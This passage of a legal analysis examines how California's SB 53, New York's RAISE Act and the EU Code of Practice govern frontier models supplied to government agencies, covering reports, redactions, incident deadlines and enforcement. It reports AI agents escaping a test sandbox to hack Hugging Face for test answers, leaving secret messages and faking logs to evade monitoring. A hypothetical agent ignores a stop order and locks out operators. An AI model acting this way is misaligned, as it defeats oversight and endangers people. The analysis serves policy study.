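Fine-tuning by the agency is harder to classify. An agency that trains a model further on its own files is in a sense developing it, but the definition also lists "modification" among the things a third party does with a deployed model. The two provisions are most consistent if the exception covers a partner that helps the developer build the model, while supplying a finished model to a customer that adapts it for its own use counts as deployment.

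If a developer's security-cleared staff run the model and send the agency only the results, no third party has access to the model. The developer has therefore not deployed it and does not have to publish a transparency report. A large developer must still send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use, normally every three months, and the state keeps these summaries confidential. The acts allow redactions only in published documents, so a developer that needed to leave classified details out of a summary would have to rely on federal secrecy law.

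### When a government version needs its own report

A frontier model that a developer trains from scratch for an agency is plainly new, so it needs its own transparency report. Neither act specifies how much an existing model must be modified for the change to be "substantial". A large developer sets its own test, which it must explain in its published framework. Smaller frontier developers are not required to have a framework and must apply the statutory wording alone.

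A change to a model could sensibly be treated as a substantial modification when the existing report no longer describes the new version accurately. If a developer trains its public model further on manuals for reading satellite images, then repeats its tests for weapons and cyberattacks and gets the same results, a new report would add little. But if the further training teaches the model to answer questions about pathogens that the public model refuses, the old report describes a safeguard that the new version lacks. That should count as a substantial modification even if the training took very little computing power.

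Some important changes might not count as modifications. Many safeguards are separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. If a developer switches off those filters for a federal biodefence laboratory but doesn't change the weights, it can argue that it hasn't modified the *model* and so owes no new report. The state could answer that both acts define an AI model broadly, as an "engineered or machine-based system", which might include the filters. A developer could settle this by stating in its framework that removing a major safeguard counts as a substantial modification.

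### What the report must contain

The first six rows of the table apply to every frontier developer and the last three only to large ones.

| Required item | What a secret deployment can make hard to state |
|---|---|
| The developer's website and a way to contact it | Nothing |
| Release date | When an agency received the version |
| Languages | An added language may suggest which country the agency is watching |
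| Types of output, such as text or images | Usually nothing |
| Intended uses | The agency's tasks |
| "Generally applicable" restrictions on use | Special terms, if they apply to every user of the version |
| Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | Weaknesses in the version, and scores on tests that use classified material |
| The extent to which outside evaluators took part | Usually little, since the acts don't ask for names |
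| Other steps taken under the framework | Security arrangements at the agency's site |

The only terms the report must include are "generally applicable" ones, such as a developer's usual terms for everyone who uses its public model. If the developer negotiates looser terms with one agency for the same model, the report doesn't have to mention them. If the agency is the only customer for a separate version, however, the agency's terms are generally applicable because they apply to all of that version's users.

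The acts don't specify how much detail a developer must give about a model's intended uses, which helps a developer with a secret customer. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) named intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation as national-security uses of Anthropic's Claude. A transparency report could describe uses in equally general terms without revealing an operation.

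Both acts also allow a report to be part of a larger document, such as a system card, the technical description many developers publish with a new model. A developer could therefore add a short section on the government version to the public model's card.

### The redaction rule in California and New York

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both let a developer redact what it publishes where necessary to protect US national security, public safety, or the developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, or to comply with federal or state law. The texts reproduced by AGORA and the New York State Senate use almost identical wording for this. The developer initially decides what is necessary, and neither redaction provision requires an official to approve the decision.

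Because the rule mentions only US national security, a developer that supplies the British defence ministry can't redact a report solely to protect British national security. The developer could argue that harm to a close ally also harms the United States, or it could use another ground, such as trade secrets or American export-control law.

The developer can explain a redaction briefly. It might write that it removed two test results for a government version because the tests drew on classified material. If it must also keep secret that it has a government customer, it could say only that it removed some test results for national-security reasons.

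It is less clear whether a developer may withhold a whole report. The rule allows redactions "to those documents", which implies that the developer publishes a document. On this reading, a developer could comply by publishing a page with only a website, a contact address and an explanation of what is missing, but not by publishing nothing. But even a nearly empty page reveals that a new version exists. If that fact is classified, the federal ban on disclosing it should override the state duty to publish.

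The developer must keep the unredacted text for five years, but the redaction rule doesn't require sending it to the state, so it is mainly useful as evidence in a later investigation. Keeping classified text may be difficult. Federal rules require approved storage, and a contractor can normally keep classified material for only two years after a contract ends unless the agency agrees to a longer period. A developer should get that agreement at the start, or put the classified details of its assessment in a separate annex.

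### How classification law limits what a developer may say

An authorised federal official can classify information if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security. The agency gives its contractor written guidance on which parts of the work are classified, and an employee who discloses them without permission can go to prison. Contractors on classified contracts need the government's approval to publish even unclassified information about the contract. An agency will therefore probably review a draft of any transparency report on its version of a model.

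This gives the agency a lot of influence over the report, but the agency can't classify everything. The government may generally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. If a developer tested whether its public model could help someone make nerve agents before any agency bought the model, the sale doesn't make those results secret. The agency is more likely to classify its own identity, its tasks, the data used for fine-tuning and the scores on classified tests. In many cases, the developer could publish the original model's results in full and explain that it has redacted the results for the government version.

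The classification rules prohibit officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment. A developer that suspects this can challenge the classification through official channels, but it can't publish the information in the meantime.

Nuclear weapons are a special case because secrecy can affect even a report on an ordinary commercial model. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about weapon design is secret from the moment it exists, and the government maintains that this is so even when a private person produces it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context". A developer that wants to know whether its public model could help design a warhead may need a government laboratory to run the test, and may then be unable to publish the result.

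### What the EU Code requires and lets developers redact

In Europe, the fullest documents go to a regulator, the AI Office. Developers that sign the EU Code of Practice send it their framework and a Model Report on each model with systemic risk. The safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) requires signatories to provide the framework unredacted within five business days of approving it. They must provide the Model Report by the time they place the model on the market, and may redact it only where redactions are "required by national security laws to which Signatories are subject".

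The Code allows national-security redactions in what the AI Office receives, but only in the Model Report. A developer has no express right to redact a classified arrangement described in its framework, so it should leave such details out when it writes the framework.

| Document | Reader | Permitted removals | Duty to explain them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published framework or transparency report, California and New York | Public | Where necessary for trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, US national security or compliance with law | Yes, as far as the concern permits |
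| Framework under the EU Code | AI Office | None | Not applicable |
| Model Report under the EU Code | AI Office | Only what national-security laws require | None stated |
| Published summaries under the EU Code | Public | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information | None stated |

The exception for Model Reports is narrower than the state rule because it applies only when a law requires the redaction. A developer can't rely on its own view that secrecy would be wise, or on a confidentiality clause that no national-security law supports. But the exception isn't limited to the laws of EU countries, so an American developer bound by US classification law can use it.

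OpenAI names an Irish subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, as the provider of its systemic-risk models in the EU and makes it responsible for complying with the Code. If the American parent supplies a model to the Pentagon, it generally can't share classified details with an Irish company without US government approval. The subsidiary might then send the AI Office a report that has no redactions but omits facts it was never given.

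A Model Report must also contain more revealing material than an American transparency report. The developer must list the topics on which it intends the model to refuse instructions, and supply the system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before a user writes anything). It must also describe customers' past and expected uses of the model, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If an evaluation is built on classified reports, those samples could be the most secret part of the document.

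The Code addresses a government version with its filters off more clearly than the state acts do. It defines "model" to include versions with different safeguards, and its references to a model's systemic risk generally include the most advanced versions with "limited or no" safeguards. Signatories must describe the versions in use, so an unfiltered version at an American laboratory could belong in the Model Report on a model that the developer also sells in Europe, though US law might require the developer to redact some of the description.

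The developer must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case that the risks are acceptable. Not every new version meets this test, but further training, new tools or a material change in how customers use the model could. If the developer deliberately makes such a change, it must finish the update before offering the changed model on the EU market. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

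Article 78 of the AI Act requires the AI Office to keep what it receives confidential, and protects trade secrets, public and national security interests, and information classified under EU or national law. This should reassure a developer worried about competitors, but the developer would still need US authorisation to send the Office American classified information.

The Code doesn't list national security as a reason for removing details from the summaries that signatories publish, but this makes little difference because a summary can leave out an agency's name or tasks anyway.

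The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as signatories to the Code, and xAI as a signatory to only the safety and security chapter. It does not list Meta. A developer that hasn't signed can't rely on the Code's redaction exception and would have to agree with the Commission on how to handle classified material.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

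In June 2025 Anthropic publicly announced Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security customers, and a person familiar with the product said the models could operate in top-secret environments, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025). OODA Loop's *Anthropic unveils custom AI models for US national security customers* quotes the announcement's assurance that the models "refuse less" when handling classified information and had undergone "the same rigorous safety testing" as other Claude models. This assurance covers the testing process, but not how the models performed or whether refusing less changed the results.

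Anthropic published its framework for SB 53, the Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025. In the post introducing it, Anthropic says the framework covers "our frontier models" and doesn't mention government versions. Taken literally, that phrase includes any version of Claude Gov above the compute threshold.

Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a narrower scope. It requires regular risk reports to cover "all publicly deployed models" and some models that the company uses internally. A model that only intelligence agencies can use isn't publicly deployed or clearly internal, so the policy doesn't clearly require a report to cover it. The policy also allows redactions for "national security restrictions" and for contractual obligations to third parties, a ground that the state acts don't list. But Anthropic promises to disclose that each redaction exists, and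 to get an outside review if a report on a highly capable model leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk. The reviewers would see everything except what the company must withhold to comply with the law or protect its legal rights.

Anthropic has gone beyond that minimum at least once. Its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 includes alignment assessments, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. One section of these, about a page long, is headed "Claude Gov (Claude Sonnet 4.5)". Another section of the report covers Opus 4.6 "with reduced refusals". So a developer can publish at least something about the safety of a model built for classified work. The report was voluntary, though, and Anthropic hasn't disclosed whether training Sonnet 4.5 took more than 10^26 operations, so outsiders can't tell whether state law would require a report on its government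 version.

OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May. The document serves as both its SB 53 framework and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. It does not mention or exempt government versions. OpenAI applies it to covered models that it has "deployed externally", which would ordinarily include a model supplied to an agency. OpenAI also chooses safeguards by "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy". That wording would let it give a small group of vetted government users fewer restrictions than the public without changing the framework.

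The framework also has no explicit criteria for when a model is "substantially modified", although California requires a large developer to describe how it decides this. The closest passages cover updates to EU Model Reports and the lighter tests that OpenAI may run when it releases an updated model or suspects that a model's risks have materially changed. If OpenAI took a model above the compute threshold and fine-tuned it for the Air Force, readers couldn't tell from the framework whether the company would consider a new transparency report necessary.

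## Reporting an incident that happens in a government deployment

If someone is hurt by a model that a government agency is using, the model's developer may have to file an incident report with a state. The federal-activity exclusion limits this duty less than it limits the framework duty. Both state acts list four kinds of critical safety incident, and the exclusion affects only the two that depend on the definition of catastrophic risk.

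### The four kinds of incident

| Incident | Harm required | Does the exclusion affect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, tampering with or theft of model weights | Death or bodily injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises | Harm resulting from that risk | Yes |
| Loss of control of a model | Death or bodily injury | No |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this | None, but the behaviour must show materially increased catastrophic risk | Yes |

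Suppose foreign spies copy a model's weights from an Air Force server and use them in an attack that injures a hospital patient. The developer must report the theft even if the Air Force was using the model lawfully, unless a federal contract or secrecy law overrides that duty.

One injury is enough to make weight theft or loss of control a reportable incident. Legislators have described the thresholds differently. At a California Assembly hearing on 10 August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, mentioned death or injury to 50 people or a billion dollars in damage, according to the transcript published by CalMatters. Those figures come from the definition of catastrophic risk. The background paper for the hearing, the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), mentions bodily injury but leaves out deception,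 the only kind of incident that requires no harm.

California's legislature probably meant to exclude thefts of model weights that injure nobody from SB 53's list of reportable incidents. In the text reproduced by AGORA, the separate list in the law's whistleblower chapter includes weight thefts that damage property, but the reporting list doesn't.

The dispute over the exclusion's breadth also matters less for incident reporting than for frameworks. If a model escapes from an agency and injures someone, the developer must report a loss of control under both the narrow and the broad reading. The choice of reading matters mainly when an escape causes over $1 billion in damage but no injuries, because only the catastrophic-risk category could then apply.

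Neither act defines loss of control. OpenAI's witness at the August hearing said the company considers several factors, including whether a model is pursuing the objective it was given and whether humans could contain its actions. A developer could use the first factor to argue that an agent is still under control if it ignores an order to stop but keeps working on its assigned task. That argument seems weak, because both acts refer elsewhere to a model evading the control of its "developer or user", and a user who can't stop a model has lost control of it in the ordinary sense.

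The deception category is poorly suited to classified deployments. The model must deceive its developer, so an incident in which an agent lies only to its military operators doesn't qualify. The model must also be trying to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. If the developer has no monitoring on the agency's network, that leaves only the controls it built in, such as a safeguard that blocks certain commands.

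If officers use a model to plan a lawful missile strike and the strike goes as ordered, it isn't a reportable incident, because nobody has stolen the weights or lost control of the model.

### From discovery to the yearly summary

| | California | New York | EU, for Code signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that it occurred, or learning enough for a reasonable belief | Becoming aware of the model's involvement |
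| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | Same | No separate deadline |
| Recipient of the report | Office of Emergency Services (OES) | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Follow-up | Optional | Optional | Updates at least every four weeks until resolved; final report within 60 days of resolution |
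| Government's yearly summary | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | None under the Code |

The California State Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 counted California's 15 days from the incident. On that reading, a report from a classified network would often be late before the developer knew of the incident. New York's reference to a reasonable belief prevents a developer from waiting until its investigation is complete. The RAISE Act joins its two starting points with "or", so a developer might claim the later one. But the reasonable-belief test would then have no effect, so a court would probably apply whichever came first.

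In both states the report needs only a "short and plain statement" of what happened and a few basic details, including whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. In California, the developer files it through a portal run by the Cybersecurity Integration Center in the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES). Members of the public can use the portal too, so an injured worker could report an incident that the developer never learned about. OES must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's.

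The 24-hour rule is instead meant to get a warning to someone who can act on it. The warning can go to any appropriate law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction, and need not go to the state's AI office. Both acts make the ordinary deadline "subject to" this rule but don't specify whether an urgent warning replaces the later report, so a careful developer would send both.

California's attorney general or OES may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or an appropriate state agency, but must first "strongly consider" any risk to national security. In New York, according to a summary of RAISE by IRMI, a risk and insurance publisher, the office may send reports to other governmental entities at its discretion. It may consider national security but doesn't have to. New York could therefore share a report about a federal agency's deployment more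 widely than California would.

The yearly summaries will reveal little about any single event. They contain anonymised, combined information, and both states must leave out anything that would compromise national security. Johnson (2025) pointed out before SB 53 took effect that the public won't learn which models were involved. If a state receives only one or two reports in a year, even a combined figure could identify an incident, so officials may remove most of the detail. A classified incident could still be included in the total, because a count alone would rarely endanger national security.

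### The EU duty and the Code's deadlines

Article 55 of the EU AI Act sets no deadline in days for reporting a serious incident, but the Code sets deadlines for its signatories. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for a breach of fundamental-rights obligations or serious harm to health, property or the environment. A signatory must report even if it only suspects with reasonable likelihood that the model was the cause.

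The category for cybersecurity breaches includes theft of a model's weights, whether by an outsider or by the model itself. If spies copied a model from a European defence ministry's network and nobody was hurt, a signatory would have five days to report the theft, but neither California nor New York would require a report.

The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI *system*. The ministry's tool is still an AI system even though the EU exclusion means the Act doesn't regulate it, so a malfunction in it can still be a serious incident, though the developer might argue otherwise. If the model duties apply despite the exclusion, as they do on the textual reading, the reporting duty probably does too. On the competence reading, a developer that built a model only for the ministry would not have to report.

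The Code lets signatories leave information protected by American secrecy law out of a Model Report, but not out of an incident report. Signatories must provide a root-cause analysis, including the inputs that led to the harmful output, and may redact incident reports only as far as "other Union law" requires. An American developer would still have to obey the secrecy law, and would have to explain to the AI Office why its report was incomplete.

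### An example: an agent escapes control on 1 March

Suppose an American agency uses a frontier model as an agent on a classified network to run the loading equipment at a military depot in Nevada. The developer also sells the model in California, New York and the EU. On 1 March 2027, the agent ignores an order to stop, locks its operators out and keeps the equipment moving. Two technicians are injured, one seriously, before staff cut the power.

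The developer first learns of this at noon on 8 March, when the agency tells one of the developer's security-cleared engineers. On 15 March the developer finishes checking the logs and confirms that the model caused the accident.

| Date in 2027 | What happens or falls due |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The incident; no reporting period starts because the developer doesn't know |
| 8 March, noon | The developer learns enough for a reasonable belief |
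| 11 March, noon | New York report |
| 15 March | The developer confirms the cause |
| 23 March | California report; first EU report, if that duty applies |
| 20 April | First EU update, if the incident is unresolved and the first report went in on 23 March |

This incident is a loss of control causing bodily injury, so the developer must report it to both states, even though the agency was acting lawfully and only two people were hurt. The location probably doesn't matter. The New York State Senate's text of RAISE covers models that developers deploy at least partly in New York and doesn't require the incident to happen there. SB 53 has no rule about where an incident must occur.

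The developer might argue that it "discovered" the incident only when it confirmed the cause on 15 March, which would move the California deadline to 30 March. The act doesn't settle this. Filing by 23 March avoids the argument, and the developer can amend the report if its first account is wrong.

Because staff stopped the agent on the first day, the 24-hour rule doesn't apply when the developer learns of the incident a week later. It would apply if the same agent were still running at a second depot and could injure someone there. The developer would then have until noon on 9 March to warn an appropriate authority, and the military police at that depot would probably qualify.

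The EU duty is the least certain. Article 55 doesn't explicitly require an incident to happen in Europe, but it is part of a set of duties about systemic risk in the EU, and a loading accident in Nevada has little obvious connection to that risk. The developer would have a weaker case for not reporting if the accident revealed a fault that could affect European customers. If the agent had also copied its own weights out of the network, the Code's five-day deadline would fall on 13 March.

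### What the developer can't see

In the example, the developer learned of the incident only because the agency told it, and neither state act required the agency to do so. If the agency had waited until 2029 to tell the developer, the state deadlines would not have started until then.

On a classified network, the agency usually keeps the usage logs. At the August hearing, the witness from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory described the extreme case, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. His laboratory can use them on classified networks, and their developers cannot observe that use or cut it off. A developer that installs a closed model on an agency's network may see just as little, unless its contract gives it access.

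The witness slightly overstated the companies' monitoring when telling legislators that the companies had found the summer's incidents because they could see how people used their models. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the AI platform Hugging Face detected and stopped an intrusion by OpenAI's models days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing. A company that can miss an attack that starts on its own servers is much less likely to notice one on a network it can't enter.

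Cleared staff solve part of the problem but create another, because courts generally treat what an employee learns on the job as something the company knows. The engineer in the example may therefore have started New York's reporting period on 8 March, even if secrecy rules prevented her from telling the colleagues who file the company's reports. A developer with classified customers would benefit from having at least one cleared lawyer who can decide what to file.

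The developer could also negotiate a contract term requiring the agency to notify it promptly of any injury or loss of control, in a form that it can pass on. The state acts give large developers some reason to ask for such a term, because their frameworks must describe how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. A framework that relied entirely on server logs would have an obvious gap for models on government networks. The EU Code requires more active effort from signatories, who must check sources such as police and media reports and make it easier for users and other companies to report incidents to them.

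### Whether the state can receive the report

A state official without a security clearance can't lawfully receive classified information. The instructions in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describe a confidential portal but don't explain what to do with classified material. Keeping reports from the public doesn't make the portal an approved system for classified information.

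California may have some officials with security clearances who could help. The OES division that houses the Cybersecurity Integration Center also includes the State Threat Assessment Center, and the federal government gives clearances to some staff at such state intelligence centres. But a clearance covers material only up to a certain level, and the agency must also agree that the official needs to know the information. New York's office is part of a department that mainly supervises banks and insurers, so it seems less likely to have cleared staff.

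The simplest solution is to write an unclassified report. In the depot example, the developer could state that on 1 March a model supplied to a customer kept operating after an order to stop, and that two people were injured. The report could leave out the customer's identity, the place and the task. It would probably satisfy the requirement for a short and plain statement, but it would do little to help the state work out whether other customers face the same danger.

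If the agency has classified even the fact that an accident happened, federal secrecy law overrides the state duty to report it for as long as that fact stays classified. A member of the public who saw an ambulance leave the depot could still submit a report through California's portal.

SB 53 limits access within OES to people with a "specific need to know", but only for reports related to a developer's internal use of its models. RAISE has a similar limit that also covers only those reports. Neither state gives this protection to an incident report about a government customer, although both exempt such a report from public-records requests. An agency worried about leaks has a reason to want the report to go to a federal office instead.

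### Replacing the state report with a federal one

Both acts let the state office designate, by regulation, a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the state's own reporting rules. The federal standard must be substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. The federal standard doesn't have to require any report to the state.

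A designated federal standard applies only to developers that declare to the state office that they intend to use it. Such a developer complies with the state's incident rules to the extent that it meets the federal ones. If it misses a federal deadline, it also violates the state act. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal standard stops meeting the conditions for it.

In California, this could work well for classified deployments. A federal rule could direct the developer to report to a cleared office in Washington that can read the full account, and the developer wouldn't have to send California a copy. But OES would know less, and its yearly summary might omit the incident, because the summary covers only incidents that OES has reviewed.

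New York also requires a developer using the federal route to send the state office a copy of each critical safety incident report at the same time as it reports to the federal authorities. If the report is classified, the developer can't lawfully send the copy to officials who lack clearance. The office could use its rulemaking power to accept an unclassified version, but the act refers to "copies".

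California doesn't appear to have designated any federal rule. At the August hearing, Jonathan Snow, deputy director of homeland security at OES, said the federal government had yet to provide a nationwide framework for catastrophic AI risk, and the OES reporting page directs developers only to the state's own portal. New York's reporting duty hasn't started, and its office also has little to designate without a federal standard. Reporting to the EU's AI Office can't replace reporting to either state, because the designated standard must be federal.

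### The incidents of 2026

None of the AI incidents that became public in 2026 appears to have involved a government deployment. Snow told the hearing that the recent intrusions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta systems came from models that the companies were training or testing internally, and that the public knew about them through voluntary disclosure. When Bauer-Kahan asked him whether the portal had received any reports, he didn't mention any, but said that OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic and that OpenAI's hack had not met the threshold. Reports are confidential, so a developer could have filed one about a government customer without the public knowing.

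The hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models is the best evidence of how California interprets its list. During a test of hacking ability, the models broke out of an isolated environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers. They carried out about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to the Assembly's background paper. There were no reported deaths or injuries, which rules out two of the four categories, and the damage was apparently far below $1 billion.

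Whether the incident counts as deception is harder to decide. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. That looks like an attempt to deceive OpenAI and avoid its monitoring. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exception covers only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and this one was designed to measure hacking.

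OpenAI's better argument is that the behaviour didn't show *materially increased* catastrophic risk. Snow didn't say which condition the hack failed to meet, and he spoke before METR published its report in late August. OES later told Mission Local only that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". If the state reads the deception category that strictly, a developer that learned an AI agent had faked its logs on a government agency's network would probably have no duty to report it either, unless someone was hurt.

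Few companies may have had a duty to report. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) counted only two publicly known frontier developers in late January, OpenAI and xAI, though Kaplan's later post implies that Anthropic is one too. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The Carnegie report (Ziosi et al.) also concludes that California will need to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

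## Who can enforce the duties, report a breach or sue

If a developer fails to report an incident on a government network, California's attorney general can sue the developer for a civil penalty, and from 2027 New York's can too. The European Commission can fine the developer. None of the three can use these laws to punish the agency that was running the model.

### Maximum penalties

| | California | New York | European Union |
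|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General | European Commission |
| Maximum | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Ceiling for three failures to report | $3 million | $7 million | No fixed amount per failure |
| Who pays | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Providers of general-purpose AI models |

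In both states, a large developer risks a penalty if it fails to publish or send a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework. It also risks one if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework, unless it made the statement in good faith and with reasonable grounds. The amount depends on how serious the violation is.

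New York's $7 million is $1 million for the first failure plus $3 million for each of the other two. That assumes the second and third failures count as "subsequent" violations even if the attorney general sues over all three at once. The act doesn't define "subsequent", so a developer with no earlier judgment against it could argue that the maximum for all three is $3 million. A developer that failed to report the same three incidents to both states could owe up to $10 million in total.

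These are small sums for a company with over $500 million in revenue. The EU's percentage exceeds €15 million once turnover passes €500 million, so a developer with turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale, whereas the penalty sections of the state acts provide only for monetary penalties.

New York's office in the Department of Financial Services can impose one further penalty without going to court. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, the office can, after notice and a hearing, penalize a large developer $1,000 a day for operating in the state without a current disclosure statement.

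If a company with $400 million in revenue trained a frontier model for the Army and failed to report a critical safety incident, it would face no penalty under either state act. California's attorney general might still use the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows a civil penalty of up to $2,500 for each business practice that breaks another law. SB 53 leaves existing remedies in place, so this option should remain available.

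Neither state act covers a federal agency that only uses a frontier model, because both acts place their duties on developers. New York's definition of "person" also excludes government bodies, and a state can't fine a federal agency without Congress's consent. In the EU, national authorities can supervise a police force that uses a high-risk system, although each country decides to what extent it fines its own public bodies. The AI Act doesn't give any authority power over a defence ministry's use of AI if that use falls under the Act's exclusion.

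### Enforcement so far

In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by breaking its own safety commitments when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The group couldn't sue for a penalty, because SB 53 lets only the attorney general do that.

California's largest action against OpenAI relies on laws older than SB 53. The state had decided that SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face hack, but Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on the company at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

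California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the public-nuisance statute, but not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and that it misled the public about its safeguards. He also alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

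The older laws give the state two advantages: Bonta doesn't have to show that the hack was a critical safety incident, and he can ask the court to order OpenAI to stop the risky testing. Neither law contains SB 53's exclusion for lawful federal activity.

A state would find it hard to use court orders against a federal deployment. An order that stopped a developer from supplying the Air Force would come close to state control of a military operation, and a court would probably refuse it. The state would have a better chance with an order requiring the developer to monitor AI agents on its own servers.

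The state would also struggle to get evidence. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. Classified logs would be even harder to get, because the developer couldn't lawfully hand over any copies it had. New York's office could reduce the problem for unclassified deployments, because RAISE lets it consider rules requiring more information after an incident.

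In August, OpenAI requested changes to SB 53 that would extend it to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). The changes would have little effect on a finished model that an agency is already using.

### Employees who report a danger

When a government agency's AI deployment goes wrong, the developer's staff may be the only people outside the agency who know. SB 53's whistleblower chapter, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It bars developers from punishing them for reporting to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager.

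The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53's rules on frameworks and reporting. The chapter's definition of catastrophic risk repeats the exclusion for lawful federal activity, which narrows the first ground.

Suppose the Pentagon lawfully authorises a model to attack foreign computer networks without human oversight, and a safety engineer at the developer warns the attorney general that the model could cause a deadly blackout. Her warning may not qualify as a report of danger, because the risk comes from lawful federal activity. But if she also reports that the developer skipped tests its framework required, she is reporting a violation of the act, whoever the customer is.

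She might also succeed on the danger ground if she had good reason to think the operation was illegal, even if a court later disagreed, because the chapter's test is whether she had reasonable cause for her belief.

California's general whistleblower law also protects employees outside the safety team when they report suspected violations of federal, state or local law to a government agency or a manager. It doesn't protect an engineer who reports a federal use that she thinks is legal but too dangerous, and SB 53 probably doesn't either.

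When SB 53 does apply, it gives employees who sue over retaliation useful advantages. The employee must show that her report probably contributed to the retaliation. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can order temporary relief, which stays in force during an appeal, and can make a losing developer pay her legal fees. However, a secrecy term in a direct federal contract may override some of these protections.

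Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. They must also share the reports with their officers and directors every quarter, but need not share a report with an officer or director it accuses.

The March 2026 rewrite of RAISE removed its whistleblower protection. Employees in New York must now rely on the state's general whistleblower law, section 740 of the Labor Law, which protects people who report a suspected violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Section 740 has no exclusion for federal activity, so an engineer who warned about a lawful but dangerous federal deployment might have a stronger claim under it than under SB 53.

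### Cleared staff and classified information

None of these state laws lets an employee give classified information to a state official who lacks clearance, however serious the danger.

An engineer whose warning involves classified information can take it to a cleared federal official instead of a state one. SB 53 lists "a federal authority" among the permitted recipients, so an engineer who goes to the Defense Department's inspector general through approved channels can obey the secrecy rules and still claim California's whistleblower protection. But California officials may then never hear about the problem.

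Federal law also protects employees of defence contractors and subcontractors who report a violation of law related to the contract, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The report must go to an inspector general, a member of Congress or another listed recipient. The danger doesn't have to come from unlawful activity, so this law could protect the engineer whom SB 53 leaves out. It gives her no right to disclose classified information to anyone who isn't authorised to receive it.

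Contractor staff who work with intelligence agencies have weaker protection because the defence-contractor law excludes that work. A separate federal law bars retaliation against them for lawful disclosures to officials such as intelligence inspectors general or to Congress's intelligence committees. But it leaves enforcement to the president and doesn't give employees an ordinary right to sue.

The EU AI Act extends the Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive leaves national rules on classified information in place, so an employee with a classified document faces much the same difficulty in the EU.

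### Suing the US government

People injured by a model can't sue under RAISE, which expressly creates no private right of action. SB 53 lets employees sue over retaliation but gives injured members of the public no claim for damages. Injured people have to use ordinary tort law instead.

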